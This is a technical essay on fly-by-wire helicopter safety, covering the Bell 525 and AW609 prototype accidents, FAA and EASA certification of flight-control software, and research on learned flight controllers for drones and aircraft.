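The crew had already done this at seven speeds from 102 to 175 knots. At 185 knots, the highest speed permitted at the time, the rotor slowed from 100 to about 91 percent of its normal speed. In earlier runs, the crew had lowered the collective to about 50 percent of its travel or less. This time they stopped at 58 percent, and the rotor settled near 92 percent of its normal speed instead of recovering to its target of 103 percent.

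The investigators couldn't establish why the crew stopped there. The gauge showed 90 to 100 percent in green, and Bell's pilots had flown another model in that range for about 20 seconds without trouble. The crew may also have been wary of making the rotor turn too fast at such a high speed.

The 525's blades can swing slightly forwards and backwards as they rotate. In the scissors mode, neighbouring blades swing towards and away from each other, which shakes the mast. The vibration reaches the fuselage at 6.8 Hz at normal rotor speed and at 6.2 Hz at 92 percent rotor speed. About two seconds after the crew stopped lowering the collective, the helicopter began to shake at around 6 Hz.

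The shaking made the pilot's hand move the collective by an average of 0.2 inches for each g of vertical acceleration at the seat. The control law passed these movements on to the main rotor and sent matching commands to the tail rotor, because changes in collective normally need a pedal correction. Bell had fitted the cyclic with filters against such movements, but not the collective. Its engineers had shaken pilots sideways on a test rig to measure how their arms moved the new side-mounted cyclic. They had not done a vertical test for the collective, although this was the first helicopter with a side-stick collective.

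The vibration also reached the flight controls through the attitude sensors. The control laws responded as they would to a gust rocking a rigid fuselage, and their commands moved the swashplate in the same way that stirring the cyclic would, which reinforced the scissors mode. The NTSB couldn't use the flight data to separate the effect of the pilot's arm from that of the sensors, so it isn't clear whether either would have been enough alone.

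The vibration weakened when rotor speed fell below 90 percent and grew again as the speed came back towards 92. Meanwhile the collective rose twice, possibly without the pilots intending it, and each rise slowed the rotor further. At about 80 percent rotor speed, the blades began to flap far out of their normal path, and they cut off the tail boom 21 seconds into the test.

Lowering the collective or restoring full engine power might have saved the helicopter. But with vertical shaking of up to 3 g, the crew probably couldn't read the displays. The warning tone for low rotor speed was also used for at least 21 other messages. The collective had extra friction as a tactile cue when the engines exceeded a limit, but the crew may not have noticed it. Bell had also removed a function that restored full power when rotor speed dropped below 90 percent, because the tests required lower speeds.

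Vertical's *‘Severe vibrations’ caused in-flight breakup of Bell 525 prototype during OEI tests* reports that flight testing stopped for more than a year. By the time the NTSB published its report, Bell had added a filter to the collective, changed the filters on the attitude sensors, run shake tests with pilots holding the side-stick collective, and corrected its computer model to match the accident data. Bell also planned to add a distinct tone for low rotor speed and an automatic exit from the engine-failure mode, and to run flight tests at 95 to 100 percent rotor speed on single-engine power.

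The NTSB issued two safety recommendations in January 2018, both about recorders (Flight Safety Foundation, *NTSB Urges Recording Devices During Experimental Test Flights*, 2018). The prototype's cockpit voice and data recorder hadn't been working, so investigators had telemetry but no record of what the pilots said to each other.

### The AW609 prototype

Eight months earlier, on 30 October 2015, an AgustaWestland AW609 had broken up over north-western Italy, killing both test pilots. The AW609 is a tiltrotor for six to nine passengers. In fast flight, its two rotors face forwards, and it turns its nose left or right by setting the blades of one rotor at a different pitch angle from those of the other. It rolls using flaperons, which are movable surfaces on the wings.

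*Accident occurred to the AgustaWestland AW609 aircraft registration marks N609AG*, the report by Italy's accident investigators, ANSV, describes the crew's third high-speed dive of the day. The target was 293 knots, the aircraft's design dive speed. The manufacturer had tapered the rear fuselage and made the tail fin smaller. It had checked the new shape with airflow simulations and flight tests, but not in a wind tunnel, and the prototype had previously flown with this shape only up to 285 knots.

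As the aircraft came out of a turn into the dive, it began to oscillate gently in roll and then in yaw. The crew did nothing for about 19 seconds, probably because similar oscillations had died out on earlier flights. When the oscillation grew, the pilot moved the stick against the roll, which ANSV considered the correct response. About four seconds later he also used the pedals, but the oscillation kept growing.

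The control laws had turned the roll corrections into yaw commands. When the flaperons roll an AW609 to the left, they also deflect air onto the fin, which swings the nose left. The control laws therefore add a yaw command to every roll command to keep the turn coordinated. In ordinary flight, this means the pilot doesn't have to make a correction with the pedals.

The effect of a yaw command on an oscillation depends on its timing. If φ is the phase angle between the yaw command and the yaw rate, the energy that the command adds in each cycle is proportional to cos φ. At 180 degrees the command opposes the motion and damps it. At zero degrees it acts in the same direction as the motion and amplifies it. Roll and yaw don't peak together in this kind of oscillation, so a command timed to oppose the roll may be badly timed for the yaw. In the dive, the added yaw commands were in step with the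 yaw.

The sideslip, the angle between the aircraft's nose and its direction of travel, reached 10.5 degrees, exceeding the 4-degree limit for that speed. The sideways airflow made the rotor blades flap so far that those on the right struck the wing 33 seconds into the test run, and those on the left did so two seconds later. The impacts damaged fuel and hydraulic lines, and the aircraft broke up and caught fire.

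There had been a warning in July 2014, when the wing stalled during a steep turn and the resulting sideslip caused the right rotor to touch the wing lightly. The crew landed safely. A term in the control law that accumulates corrections over time had reacted too slowly to the changing airflow, leaving less yaw control for the rest of the law. The manufacturer restricted the manoeuvre and added a cockpit indication of how much yaw control this term was using. The indication came on in amber during the fatal dive, but the crew was not required to act on an amber indication.

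ANSV later tried to reproduce the accident in the manufacturer's engineering simulator but couldn't, even with the same software and flight conditions. The oscillation appeared only after the investigators greatly altered the simulated aerodynamics, and recovery was then very difficult. The manufacturer relied mainly on this simulator to check the control laws before such flights.

ANSV recommended that the FAA and EASA make sure, during certification, that the manufacturer had reviewed the aircraft's high-speed aerodynamics, using a wind tunnel if necessary. It also asked them to verify that the control laws had been reviewed, so that a pilot's input couldn't cause unexpected movements about another axis. A third recommendation asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to require flight recorders on experimental aircraft. ANSV considered ICAO's reply inadequate, and the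 FAA didn't comment. The manufacturer planned extensive wind-tunnel tests and a revision of the control laws.

### What can be done before the next test flight

Investigators did not trace the start of either oscillation to a broken part. Both aircraft had triple-redundant flight controls, but redundancy does not protect against a flaw that all the computers share, as Qantas flight 72 showed. Each function involved had a sensible purpose, but together they were hazardous in conditions that the manufacturers hadn't tested. The NTSB still blamed the severity of the 525's vibration partly on control laws that lacked protection against such feedback, and ANSV named the AW609's control laws among the causes.

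A filter can break the loop, but it also delays the pilot's deliberate movements. Bell's control-law engineers wanted little lag at 1 to 2 Hz, where pilots control the helicopter, and they had seen no reason from experience to filter the collective. A simple low-pass filter with a 3 Hz cutoff would let through 44 percent of a 6.2 Hz vibration and delay a 1 Hz movement by about 50 milliseconds.

A notch filter removes a band around one frequency and adds less delay, but its width is a compromise because the vibration doesn't stay at one frequency. Suppose engineers centre a notch on 6.2 Hz, the 525's scissors frequency at 92 percent rotor speed. A narrow notch (with a damping ratio of 0.1) delays a 1 Hz movement by only 5 milliseconds, but at normal rotor speed, where the frequency is 6.8 Hz, it lets 68 percent of the vibration through. A notch five times as wide lets only 18 percent through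 but delays the movement by 26 milliseconds. The centre could follow the measured rotor speed, but only if engineers know which vibration to remove. Filtering would not have fixed the AW609's oscillation, which was slow enough to overlap with the pilot's own corrections.

Simulation with a pilot model can reveal a harmful interaction between pilot and control laws before flight, if it includes the relevant movements of the aircraft and the pilot. Bell's model included neither the scissors mode nor the vertical movement of the pilot's arm on the collective. A Bell engineer told investigators that even a better arm model might not have revealed the problem, because nobody could have checked the rotor's aerodynamics without data from the accident.

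Pilots' arms are also hard to model because the same pilot's arm can respond differently from one run to the next. *Simulator Experiments for Aeroelastic Rotorcraft-Pilot Couplings*, by Zanoni, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, describes tests in which two pilots each did three runs holding a collective lever steady while a platform shook them. The researchers put the measured arm responses into a helicopter model and raised the gearing ratio between lever and blades. At a ratio of 0.9, the model predicted a stable helicopter for two of each pilot's three runs and an unstable one for the third. At 1.1, it predicted instability for all six runs.

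The same pilots then flew the simulated helicopter up and down between two heights. Even at 1.1 they met only small to moderate oscillations, so the shake tests had been too pessimistic, which is safer than being too optimistic. One pilot noticed that the oscillation grew when the arm was relaxed. But in an instrument-flying task, which only one pilot had flown, the arm damped vibration much less than in the shake tests. The results are preliminary, according to Zanoni and colleagues, but they show that a single measured arm response is a poor basis for a narrow safety margin.

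Test crews also expand the envelope gradually and watch how quickly oscillations die out. Suppose, with invented figures, that an oscillation halves in one cycle at 250 knots, in two at 270 and in four at 285. The decay rate falls from 1 halving per cycle to 0.5 and then 0.25, and a straight line through the last two points reaches zero at 300 knots. A crew that only noted "died out by itself" at each speed would see no trend. On the 525, the scissors mode had appeared in two earlier tests, during banked turns at normal rotor speed, and had died out quickly.

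Testing in small steps reduces risk only for the quantities that are changed gradually. Bell raised the speed gradually, but the 525 had never stayed at a rotor speed of 92 percent on single-engine power. A Bell engineer suggested afterwards that they could have tested low rotor speeds in slow flight first and then gone faster. That order would have been better, but it requires many more tests. Five speeds, five rotor speeds and three values each of weight, balance and altitude make 675 combinations, without counting the different ways a pilot might move the controls. Manufacturers have to use simulation to choose which combinations to fly, and neither Bell's model nor the AW609's simulator had shown that the fatal combination was dangerous.

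## How fly-by-wire helicopters are certified

Because flight tests can't cover every combination of conditions, regulators approve a fly-by-wire helicopter on several kinds of evidence, from analysis on paper to flights with their own pilots. Most of this evidence shows whether the computer does what its designers intended, and much less of it shows whether the intended behaviour is right when the pilot's commands conflict with the computer's.

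### From the rulebook to the test flight

An applicant first has to find the rules that assume a mechanical link between the pilot and the rotor. The FAA's *Q4 2025 Rotorcraft Issues List* (2025) includes the usual ones, on control margins, envelope protection and pre-flight checks. It also lists two gaps that are easier to overlook: interference or errors that corrupt the pilot's command signals, and control in unusual attitudes. If fly-by-wire is the only way to control the helicopter, it has to keep working when the helicopter is on its side or rotating as fast as it ever might. A control law designed only for normal attitudes could fail just as the pilot tries to recover.

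The FAA and the applicant work through each gap in an issue paper, a usually confidential document that records both sides' positions. The result may be a special condition, an agreed means of compliance, or both. For example, the FAA considers a single inceptor that combines all the pilot's controls to be beyond its existing guidance, so an applicant such as Skyryse has to agree a means of compliance for it. The FAA and the applicant also settle much of what "suitable" or "appropriate" means in practice in these papers.

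Engineers then assess the hazards, using two industry guides revised in 2023, ARP4754B on aircraft system development and ARP4761A on safety assessment methods. They start from functions rather than parts. For example, the function "limit the bank angle" could stop working with an alert, stop working without one, or act when the bank angle is normal. The first failure may be minor, because a pilot who knows the limit has gone can bank less steeply. The last is probably catastrophic, because it could roll the helicopter into the ground during low flying. This step is the most informative about authority because the applicant has to write down what happens when the computer is wrong and the pilot is right. Boeing misjudged MCAS at this step.

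The classification also determines how rigorously the developers must work. A function whose failure could be catastrophic normally needs development assurance level A. Level B is for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. If a catastrophe would require two independent functions to fail, ARP4754B allows the applicant to develop both at level B, or one at A and the other at C. A simple, independent check on bank commands can therefore reduce the work needed on a complicated control law.

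DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, bases its objectives on these levels and sets 71 for level A. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they must account for any code that doesn't trace to a requirement. DO-254 is a similar standard for complex electronic hardware, such as programmable chips.

Level A also requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the software should raise the nose if the helicopter is in low G and at least one of two sensors is working. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

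| Low G? | Sensor 1 working? | Sensor 2 working? | Raise the nose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in low G, the first and third only in sensor 1, and the last two only in sensor 2. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but the method may need as few as 11 tests.

None of these tests examines whether one working sensor should be enough to move the rotor against the pilot's wishes. If the specification allows it, the program passes. The same is true of formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that software has a stated property, such as never commanding more than 45 degrees of bank. That is far stronger evidence than a set of tests, but someone still has to choose the 45. (The FAA treats formal methods as novel and may want extra oversight of applicants who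 use them.)

Next, the applicant connects the real computers and actuators to a simulated aircraft in a laboratory. *525 Aircraft Zero, The Relentless Advanced Systems Integration Lab* describes how Bell's laboratory uses scripts to insert failures and automated checks to assess the results. The laboratory is the safest place to find out what control the pilot has left after a fault, but even automated tests can't cover every combination of faults. For example, with 200 possible faults and 20 flight conditions, testing each fault alone takes 4,000 runs, or about two weeks of continuous work at five minutes a run. Testing every pair takes 398,000 runs, or nearly four years. Analysts therefore have to choose which pairs to test, and they can miss one that matters.

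Flight testing is the last stage of certification. Companies fly their own tests for years, but the results count towards approval only after the FAA agrees that the aircraft is ready and represents the design it will certify. For fly-by-wire helicopters, the FAA wants to agree minimum standards for software and hardware maturity before its own flight tests begin. These flights test the division of authority most directly, because test pilots push against the limits and judge what they feel. They also check capabilities that the control laws could easily impair. For example, after an engine failure the pilot must be able to enter autorotation, a descent in which the airflow keeps the rotor turning, quickly enough to preserve rotor speed. The FAA confirmed to EASA that the existing FAA rule on entering autorotation is sufficient for fly-by-wire and that applicants can show compliance during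 these flights.

The last flights check function and reliability, typically for 150 hours. If a system doesn't fail in that time, testers can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less often than about once every 50 hours. These flights expose common faults and awkward handling better than they expose rare failures.

### The Bell 525 since 2011

Bell applied for the helicopter's type certificate on 15 December 2011 and first flew it in July 2015. The fatal accident a year later stopped flight testing for more than a year, but that pause accounts for only a small part of the time since.

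Bell's changing basis date shows how far the programme has slipped. An application for a transport helicopter lasts five years, and an applicant who needs longer has to accept a later basis date, which determines the rules the design must meet. The FAA gave Bell's basis date as December 2011 in its 2016 condition, December 2013 in documents from 2018, and December 2016 by 2022, when it said Bell proposed to get its certificate at the end of 2021. By August 2024 the date was December 2019. If each later basis date was set five years before the planned certificate, Bell was aiming for the end of 2018, then 2021, then 2024. A certificate issued this month would need a basis date of about December 2021. The later dates don't seem to have brought in tougher rules, since all these documents cite the same amendments to Part 29.

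Outsiders also expected certification soon. In January 2021 AIN took a newly proposed condition as a sign that certification was close. In August 2024 the FAA called certification "imminent", so it put its stability condition into force immediately instead of after the usual 30 days.

At least six special conditions cover the 525's flight controls. The table sets them beside their known counterparts for the R66.

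| Subject | Bell 525 | What Bell must do | Skyryse R66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and structures | FAA, December 2016 | Match structural strength to the likelihood of system failures | FAA, December 2024 |
| Mode annunciation | FAA, April 2018 | Show the pilots any mode that changes how they must fly | FAA, proposed April 2026 |
| Envelope protection | FAA, October 2018 | Make limits smooth, compatible with each other and safe if they fail | None known |
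| Control margin awareness | FAA, October 2018 | Make the crew aware when control travel is running out | FAA, proposed August 2026 |
| Control failures and jams | FAA, January 2022 | Show that the helicopter can land safely after them | None known |
| Longitudinal stability | FAA, August 2024 | Satisfy test pilots instead of meeting a fixed slope | FAA, May 2026 |

By March 2026 Bell had flown more than 3,000 test hours and finished all the flight testing it needed before function and reliability flying. Johnson (2026), in *Bell has ‘never been closer’ to 525 certification*, reports that two laboratory tests remained. One was a regression test of failures, which repeats earlier tests to check that later changes haven't broken anything. The other involved the final software. According to FlightGlobal, Bell estimated that the work would take six to eight weeks once it had agreed the details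 with the FAA, and 150 hours of function and reliability flying would follow.

Aviation Week's *Bell Says FAA Commences 525 System Integration Lab Trials* reports that the FAA had begun its laboratory trials by July. If they started in mid-July and took eight weeks, they ended in mid-September. At 15 flight hours a week, the remaining 150 hours would then last until late November, without allowing for repairs or paperwork. Bell could therefore still achieve its aim of a certificate in 2026, but with almost no time to spare. There was no sign of a certificate by early December.

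European operators will wait longer, because EASA has to validate the FAA's approval. Bell held 30 or 40 briefings for EASA in 2025 and received a draft validation plan. FlightGlobal expects validation to take at least a year after US approval, which would probably delay the first deliveries to the Norwegian energy company Equinor from 2026 to 2028 or later.

### The Skyryse R66 since 2023

Skyryse applied for its supplemental type certificate on 10 April 2023. The company has announced that it agreed with the FAA on all its means of compliance, including those for hardware, software and human factors. Flying's *Skyryse Automated Flight Control System Gets Closer to FAA Certification* also reports the agreement, using the system's earlier name, FlightOS, and describes a triple-redundant design with dissimilar parts. The agreement settled how Skyryse would show compliance, but the company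 still had to run and pass the tests.

In May 2025, Skyryse (2025) announced that the FAA had approved it to begin for-credit flight tests, which count towards certification. It planned to ship the first converted helicopters in 2026. Goldstein writes in *Skyryse Advances SkyOS Toward FAA Certification* that the project is in the final phases of approval.

Two of Skyryse's special conditions were still proposals when the FAA last published them, in April and August 2026. Skyryse got permission to run for-credit tests about 15 months before the FAA published its proposal on control margins. The company could have known the likely wording from issue papers, but if a public comment changed the requirement, it might have to repeat work. The FAA's stability condition for the R66 took about five and a half months to go from proposal to final rule. At the same pace, the control margin condition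 would be final in February 2027, so deliveries in 2026 look unlikely.

The FAA appears to have published no special condition on envelope protection for the R66. This is the most important gap in the programme's public record, because Skyryse says its system prevents low-G accidents by limiting what the pilot can command. The FAA lists envelope protection among the subjects that "may" need a special condition, so it could still publish one, or it could address the subject in a confidential issue paper. Without a special condition, no published requirement for the R66 would match the 525's rules on conflicting limits and on what happens after the protection fails. The general safety rules would still apply, but they cover whether the pilot or the system prevails at a limit in much less detail.

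### A new helicopter and a converted one

Bell has to show that the whole 525 meets Part 29. Skyryse is modifying the R66, which the FAA has already approved, and has to show that the changed helicopter meets either the rules in its original certificate or those in force when Skyryse applied. Years of service have already tested the R66's engine, both rotors and the physical limits of its control travel, which the FAA says SkyOS leaves unchanged.

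But they have tested them with human pilots moving the controls. An actuator that stays within the old travel can still move the blades faster, more often or at frequencies that a pilot's arm rarely produces. A pilot might move the cyclic firmly a few dozen times in a flight, while a stabilising computer makes small corrections many times a second. That can change how quickly parts wear out. The condition on systems and structures is therefore as relevant to the conversion as to the 525.

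When Bell found the vibration problem described earlier, it could have altered the rotor, the control laws or both, whereas Skyryse has to make its control laws suit a rotor that Robinson designed for mechanical control rods. But Skyryse can compare its system with the existing behaviour of the R66, and Bell had no such baseline for a completely new helicopter.

The FAA describes SkyOS as "aircraft-agnostic", and the company has also installed it on a Black Hawk, making the first flight 91 days after receiving the helicopter. Approval would take longer. Much of the evidence about the computers and their basic software could be reused, but the Black Hawk has different rotor dynamics, loads and limits, so most of the evidence about envelope protection would have to be new.

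### When the aircraft must prevent loss of control

The FAA's 2025 rule for light-sport aircraft, MOSAIC (Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification), defines an aircraft with simplified flight controls as one in which the pilot directs the flight path without handling individual control surfaces or adjusting power. Under this definition, the aircraft also prevents loss of control whatever the pilot does.

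Read literally, this definition is stricter than anything in the 525's conditions. A soft limit would not meet it if overriding the limit could lead to loss of control. A backup mode that connects the stick directly to the actuators would also be hard to reconcile with it, because that mode gives the pilot direct control of the surfaces once the protection is lost. Yet the FAA scrutinises light-sport aircraft less than transport helicopters. The manufacturer declares that its aircraft meets industry standards that the FAA has accepted.

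The FAA links the definition to pilot training. Under MOSAIC, sport pilots, whose certificate takes less training than a private one, may fly only helicopters with simplified flight controls. Any pilot in command of such an aircraft needs training and an instructor's endorsement for that model. A new pilot who takes the practical test in one receives a certificate limited to that model. So the FAA accepts that these pilots can learn fewer skills, but doesn't assume those skills will transfer to another aircraft. Sport pilots still can't fly the Skyryse R66, because a five-seat helicopter is too large under the rule.

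In the FAA-sponsored study *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle*, Martos and Duerksen (2026) simulated a vertical-takeoff aircraft with the size and performance of a Cessna Caravan and a Bell 206 helicopter. They compared two levels of automation. The lower level combined current cockpit displays with a unified control system like that of the F-35B fighter. At the higher level, the stick always set the flight path, the display was built around that path, and the system dealt with failures automatically.

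Three pilots with instrument ratings flew at the lower level, and three people with no flying experience flew at the higher one. The non-pilots flew more safely and precisely and handled emergencies more successfully. When the researchers asked the pilots to calculate weight and balance without automation, all three got it wrong.

Experience should have favoured the pilots, so the automation probably made a difference. But the groups also differed in controls, displays and failure handling, and the effects of these differences can't be separated. With three people in each group, even a result with every non-pilot ahead of every pilot would happen by chance one time in 20. The failures in the reported analysis were in the batteries and their cooling, and losing the automation would have been a much harder test for someone who had never learned to fly without it.

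Martos and Duerksen recommend that the FAA drop some requirements for pilots, add others and create a new licence category for highly automated aircraft. They also want the agency to change the rules for pilots and aircraft at the same time, which is sensible because each simplification moves work from the pilot to the system, and someone has to check that the system can do it. The study isn't FAA policy, and results from six people in a simulator would be weak evidence for changing that policy.

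### The European route

In 2019 EASA published a single special condition for the whole class of new, small aircraft that take off vertically using several lift or thrust units, such as electric air taxis. The condition sets objectives, and EASA publishes acceptable means of compliance separately, so it can revise the details without rewriting the objectives. Helicopters like the 525 and the R66 remain under the ordinary helicopter rules.

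In September 2026 the European standards body EUROCAE published ED-342, *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL*. It sets out how an applicant can use piloted simulation instead of some or all of the flight tests to show that an aircraft meets a handling requirement. It covers flight inside and outside the normal envelope, disturbed air and failures. The guidance is meant to make testing safer, quicker and cheaper.

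Simulation is most useful for conditions that are too dangerous to test in flight, such as an actuator failure at 50 feet, but engineers also have the least flight data for checking the simulator in those conditions. The AW609 and Bell 525 accidents showed that an engineering simulation can miss critical motion. Simulation is most reliable between conditions that test pilots have already flown, and an applicant who relies on it outside that range should have to show how large the model's error could be before it changed the result. The FAA is moving in the same direction. It notes that applicants have rarely used simulation data to show compliance, but that existing test methods alone can't cover today's complex flight controls.

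EASA is also simplifying its helicopter rules. AIN's *EASA Strives to Simplify Rotary-wing Rule-making* (30 November 2026) describes a survey with more than 1,000 responses. Industry respondents thought the helicopter rules were out of proportion to those for aeroplanes and saw a gap between EASA's standards and the FAA's. Human factors and development assurance are among the areas under review. The agency also wants a faster way to certify software patches that protect against cyberattacks. This could be difficult for flight controls, since even a small change may require repeating tests across the system. EASA and the FAA are working together to bring their rules closer. The announced priorities don't include a general rule for fly-by-wire.

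### Are conditions for one model slow and vague?

The publication dates for the 525 only partly support critics' claim that writing conditions model by model is slow. Its six conditions each took between three months and a year to go from proposal to final version. Two ran in parallel, so all six together took about two and a half years out of nearly fifteen. The longer delays came before the proposals were published. The FAA proposed the first condition more than four years after Bell applied, and the last more than twelve years after.

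That doesn't prove the FAA delayed Bell. The agency can't write a condition until it understands the design, and Bell was changing the design, recovering from an accident and missing its own targets. But a late condition can be expensive if the applicant has to alter finished software or repeat tests. With a general rule, Bell would at least have learned in 2011 that its pilots needed to know how much control margin remained.

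The charge of vagueness is stronger, because words such as "suitable" and "appropriate" mean little until the applicant and the FAA agree on tests. Public comments can make the wording more precise. The draft condition on mode annunciation covered any mode that "significantly" changed the helicopter's handling. Sikorsky objected that this was subjective, so the FAA added that the change must alter the pilots' main way of controlling the aircraft. The FAA also accepted Sikorsky's request to put the indication in the pilots' primary field of view. In response to EASA's questions, it changed "probable" failures to "reasonably probable" failures, a term for which its guidance gives a numerical range.

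However, few people comment on special conditions. Nobody commented on the 525's conditions on structures, envelope protection or control margins, and the last two are among the vaguest. When the FAA declined to publish the R66's control laws, it also withheld test plans, test results and extracts from the failure analysis. It pointed out that the law doesn't require it to invite comments on special conditions.

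The usual defence of waiting to write a general rule is that writing it too early would fix one design in law. The old stability rule, for example, suited mechanical controls but later became an obstacle to the 525's control laws. A fly-by-wire rule based on the 525 in 2015 might have assumed a cyclic, a collective and pedals, and Skyryse would then have needed an exception for its single stick.

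But a general rule can require a result without prescribing a design, as EASA's condition for vertical take-off aircraft does. The FAA is already close to doing this for some subjects. It reused the 525's wording on control margins and stability almost unchanged for the R66, and its issues list now directs new applicants to some of the same topics. Where the text has stayed the same for a large twin-engine helicopter and a small converted one, the FAA would learn little by proposing it again for a third model and could reasonably make it a general requirement now.

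Separate conditions still make sense for envelope protection and jams, because the right requirements depend heavily on the rotor, the actuators and the backup modes. A general rule would not remove the vagueness in either case, since a requirement loose enough to fit every design leaves the difficult decisions to the means of compliance. Publishing the means of compliance, with the thresholds and pass criteria but without the applicant's code, would do more to show how a regulator has divided authority between pilot and computer.

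## Learned controllers and the monitors that bound them

Certifying flight software depends on tracing each line of code to a requirement. Nobody can do that for a neural network, because training sets its weights and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Researchers have nevertheless flown learned controllers on drones, a business jet and a modified fighter. On the crewed aircraft, a pilot was ready to take over.

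In a shared-authority system, a learned network can infer what the pilot wants, adjust the stabilising loop in flight, replace that loop, or decide when the computer should intervene.

### Inferring what the pilot wants

A fixed control law responds to a stick movement the same way whatever the pilot's reason for it. A pilot who pushes the stick forward in cloud may want to descend, or may be disoriented and believe the nose is too high. A network that also received the pilot's gaze, the planned route and the radio messages might distinguish these cases, and the computer could then resist only the mistaken input.

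An early system of this kind used attention as a stand-in for intent. MIT's *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* (2023) describes Air-Guardian, which compared a pilot's attention with a neural network's. An eye tracker measured where the pilot was looking, and saliency maps showed which parts of an image most affected the network's output. The pilot steered when the two matched, and the computer took over if the pilot was distracted or missed something.

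In field tests of Air-Guardian, the pilot and the network worked from the same images while flying to a waypoint. MIT reports that the system made the flights less risky and more likely to reach the waypoint, but gives no figures. Feedback included a suggestion to add a bar showing when the computer was taking control, so the handover may not have been obvious.

Gaze is also an unreliable guide to intent. The system would classify a pilot as distracted if they were watching another aircraft outside the camera's view. If a pilot makes 1,000 glances an hour and the system misreads 1 percent of them, it makes ten wrong decisions an hour about who should steer. It would also be difficult to prove that the system works, because testers would have to know what the pilot intended, which a flight recorder doesn't capture.

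### Adapting the stabilising loop

Adaptation could help most when the aircraft is damaged. If a bird strike halves the elevator's effect, an adaptive controller can measure the loss and double its commands. But the aircraft's handling then changes while the pilot is also adjusting to the damage.

NASA ran into this problem when it flew neural-network adaptive controls between 2006 and 2008. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that, with control-surface faults, the results ranged from a slightly better pitch rate to occasional pilot-induced oscillations in roll. In 2009 NASA started another project to develop adaptive controls that were more intuitive and that engineers could verify thoroughly.

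Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, went further and had a controller learn to fly a Cessna Citation II business jet from nothing, in the air. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its actions by trial and error. For the first 20 to 25 seconds, the computer moved the control surfaces in a set pattern and fitted a local model of the response. For pitch, a simplified version is

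Δq_next = FΔq + GΔδ

where Δq is the latest change in pitch rate and Δδ the latest change in elevator position. From its estimates of F and G, the controller worked out commands that should keep future errors small.

The team flew 21 trials in November 2022 and August 2023, and after each one erased what the controller had learned. Five trials failed, all among the ten in which the controller learned first and then flew with fixed parameters. In two of these five, the estimated model had the wrong sign for G, which makes a controller push the nose down when it should raise it. The controller succeeded in all 11 trials in which it kept learning as it flew, including some with the landing gear or flaps down.

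Eleven successes out of 11 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 24 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The controller also handled only one axis at a time and followed computer-generated commands. Because no pilot was in the loop, the trials couldn't show whether it would avoid the oscillations NASA had found. The trials were still an achievement, and *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) calls them a world first for this category of aircraft.

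A controller that learns in flight can be mathematically proved stable, but only under stated assumptions. In *New fuzzy-RNN autopilot system for the Cessna Citation X aircraft*, Hosseini, Ghazi and Botez (2026) proved that their neural autopilot is stable and simulated it in 925 flight conditions. To simplify the design, they assumed that the autopilot's commands always have about the same effect, which they had observed in cruise. Damage to the elevator could make that assumption false, so the proof may not cover the case where adaptation would be most useful.

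A network can also adapt without changing its learned parameters, by inferring what has changed from its recent inputs. Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a real 31.5-gram quadrotor. In simulation, they trained one network to fly with the exact forces disturbing the aircraft as an input. A second network learned to estimate those forces from the last 64 sets of measurements and motor signals.

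With this estimator, the quadrotor's typical hovering error was 2.4 centimetres unloaded and 3.0 with a load equal to a quarter of its weight. A policy trained without disturbances had errors of 7.4 and 16.0 centimetres. The researchers also tried the usual remedy of training a single policy on a wide range of random disturbances. That policy oscillated badly even unloaded, with an error of 11.1 centimetres, and they judged it too unsafe to test with a load.

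The better result may not be due entirely to learning. The researchers also gave the adaptive controller a term that accumulates height error and adds thrust to remove it, a method fixed control laws have used for decades. The comparison would have been fairer if the other policies had included the same term. Saj and colleagues also warn that uneven motor wear could cause errors in the estimator, because it infers forces partly from the motor signals.

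### Replacing the control law

Replacing the control loop with a trained network could help with motions that engineers find hard to model or write rules for. *Adaptive Aerial Loco-Manipulation Policy Learning via LLM-Assisted Proactive Task Generation* (2026) describes a drone whose balance changes whenever its mechanical arm moves. The team trained a network in simulation and ran it on the drone without further training. While the arm moved, the drone's typical hovering error was 3.17 centimetres, compared with 15.55 centimetres for a conventional PID controller, which responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The network also received the arm's joint positions, and a fixed control law with the same information might have closed part of the gap.

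*Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a policy for a more violent manoeuvre. After a fall, a real quadrotor reversed its thrust to get off the ground, turned itself upright and hovered. A conventional inner loop still tracked the policy's commands and made up for some differences between the simulation and the real aircraft. Sideways drift differed most from the simulation, and the researchers blamed the optical-flow sensor, which measures motion from camera images and can be highly unreliable in some conditions.

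*RAPTOR* (2025) covers many aircraft with one policy, which commands the motors directly and adapts to quadrotors it was not trained on. According to Saj and colleagues, its developers first trained hundreds of specialised controllers and then combined them. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) points out that most developers train a learned quadrotor controller on the ground and leave it fixed in flight, which limits how well it copes with change.

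Training can also leave gaps that appear only in flight. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a learned policy flew a small aeroplane at virtual targets, in six runs at a stationary target and eight at a moving one. The aircraft flew much as it had in simulation until it reached the target. Training runs had ended at that point, but the real flights continued, and in three of the six runs at the stationary target the aircraft turned aggressively to find it again. This manoeuvre was unintended, and training had never penalised it.

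A learned controller can perform much worse in flight than in simulation and still work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) compared several learned controllers on a drone. All of them reached their targets and stayed there, but their error, weighted more heavily the longer it lasted, was 35 to 60 percent higher in real flight than in simulation.

Simulation is least reliable for some of the manoeuvres where learned control looks most attractive. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) combined a learned policy with a fixed control law to recover from spins. In 1,000 simulated trials, the combination brought two of the three controlled quantities to their targets with almost no average error. But the airflow in a spin is hard to model, so these trials are weak evidence of how the controller would perform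 in a real one.

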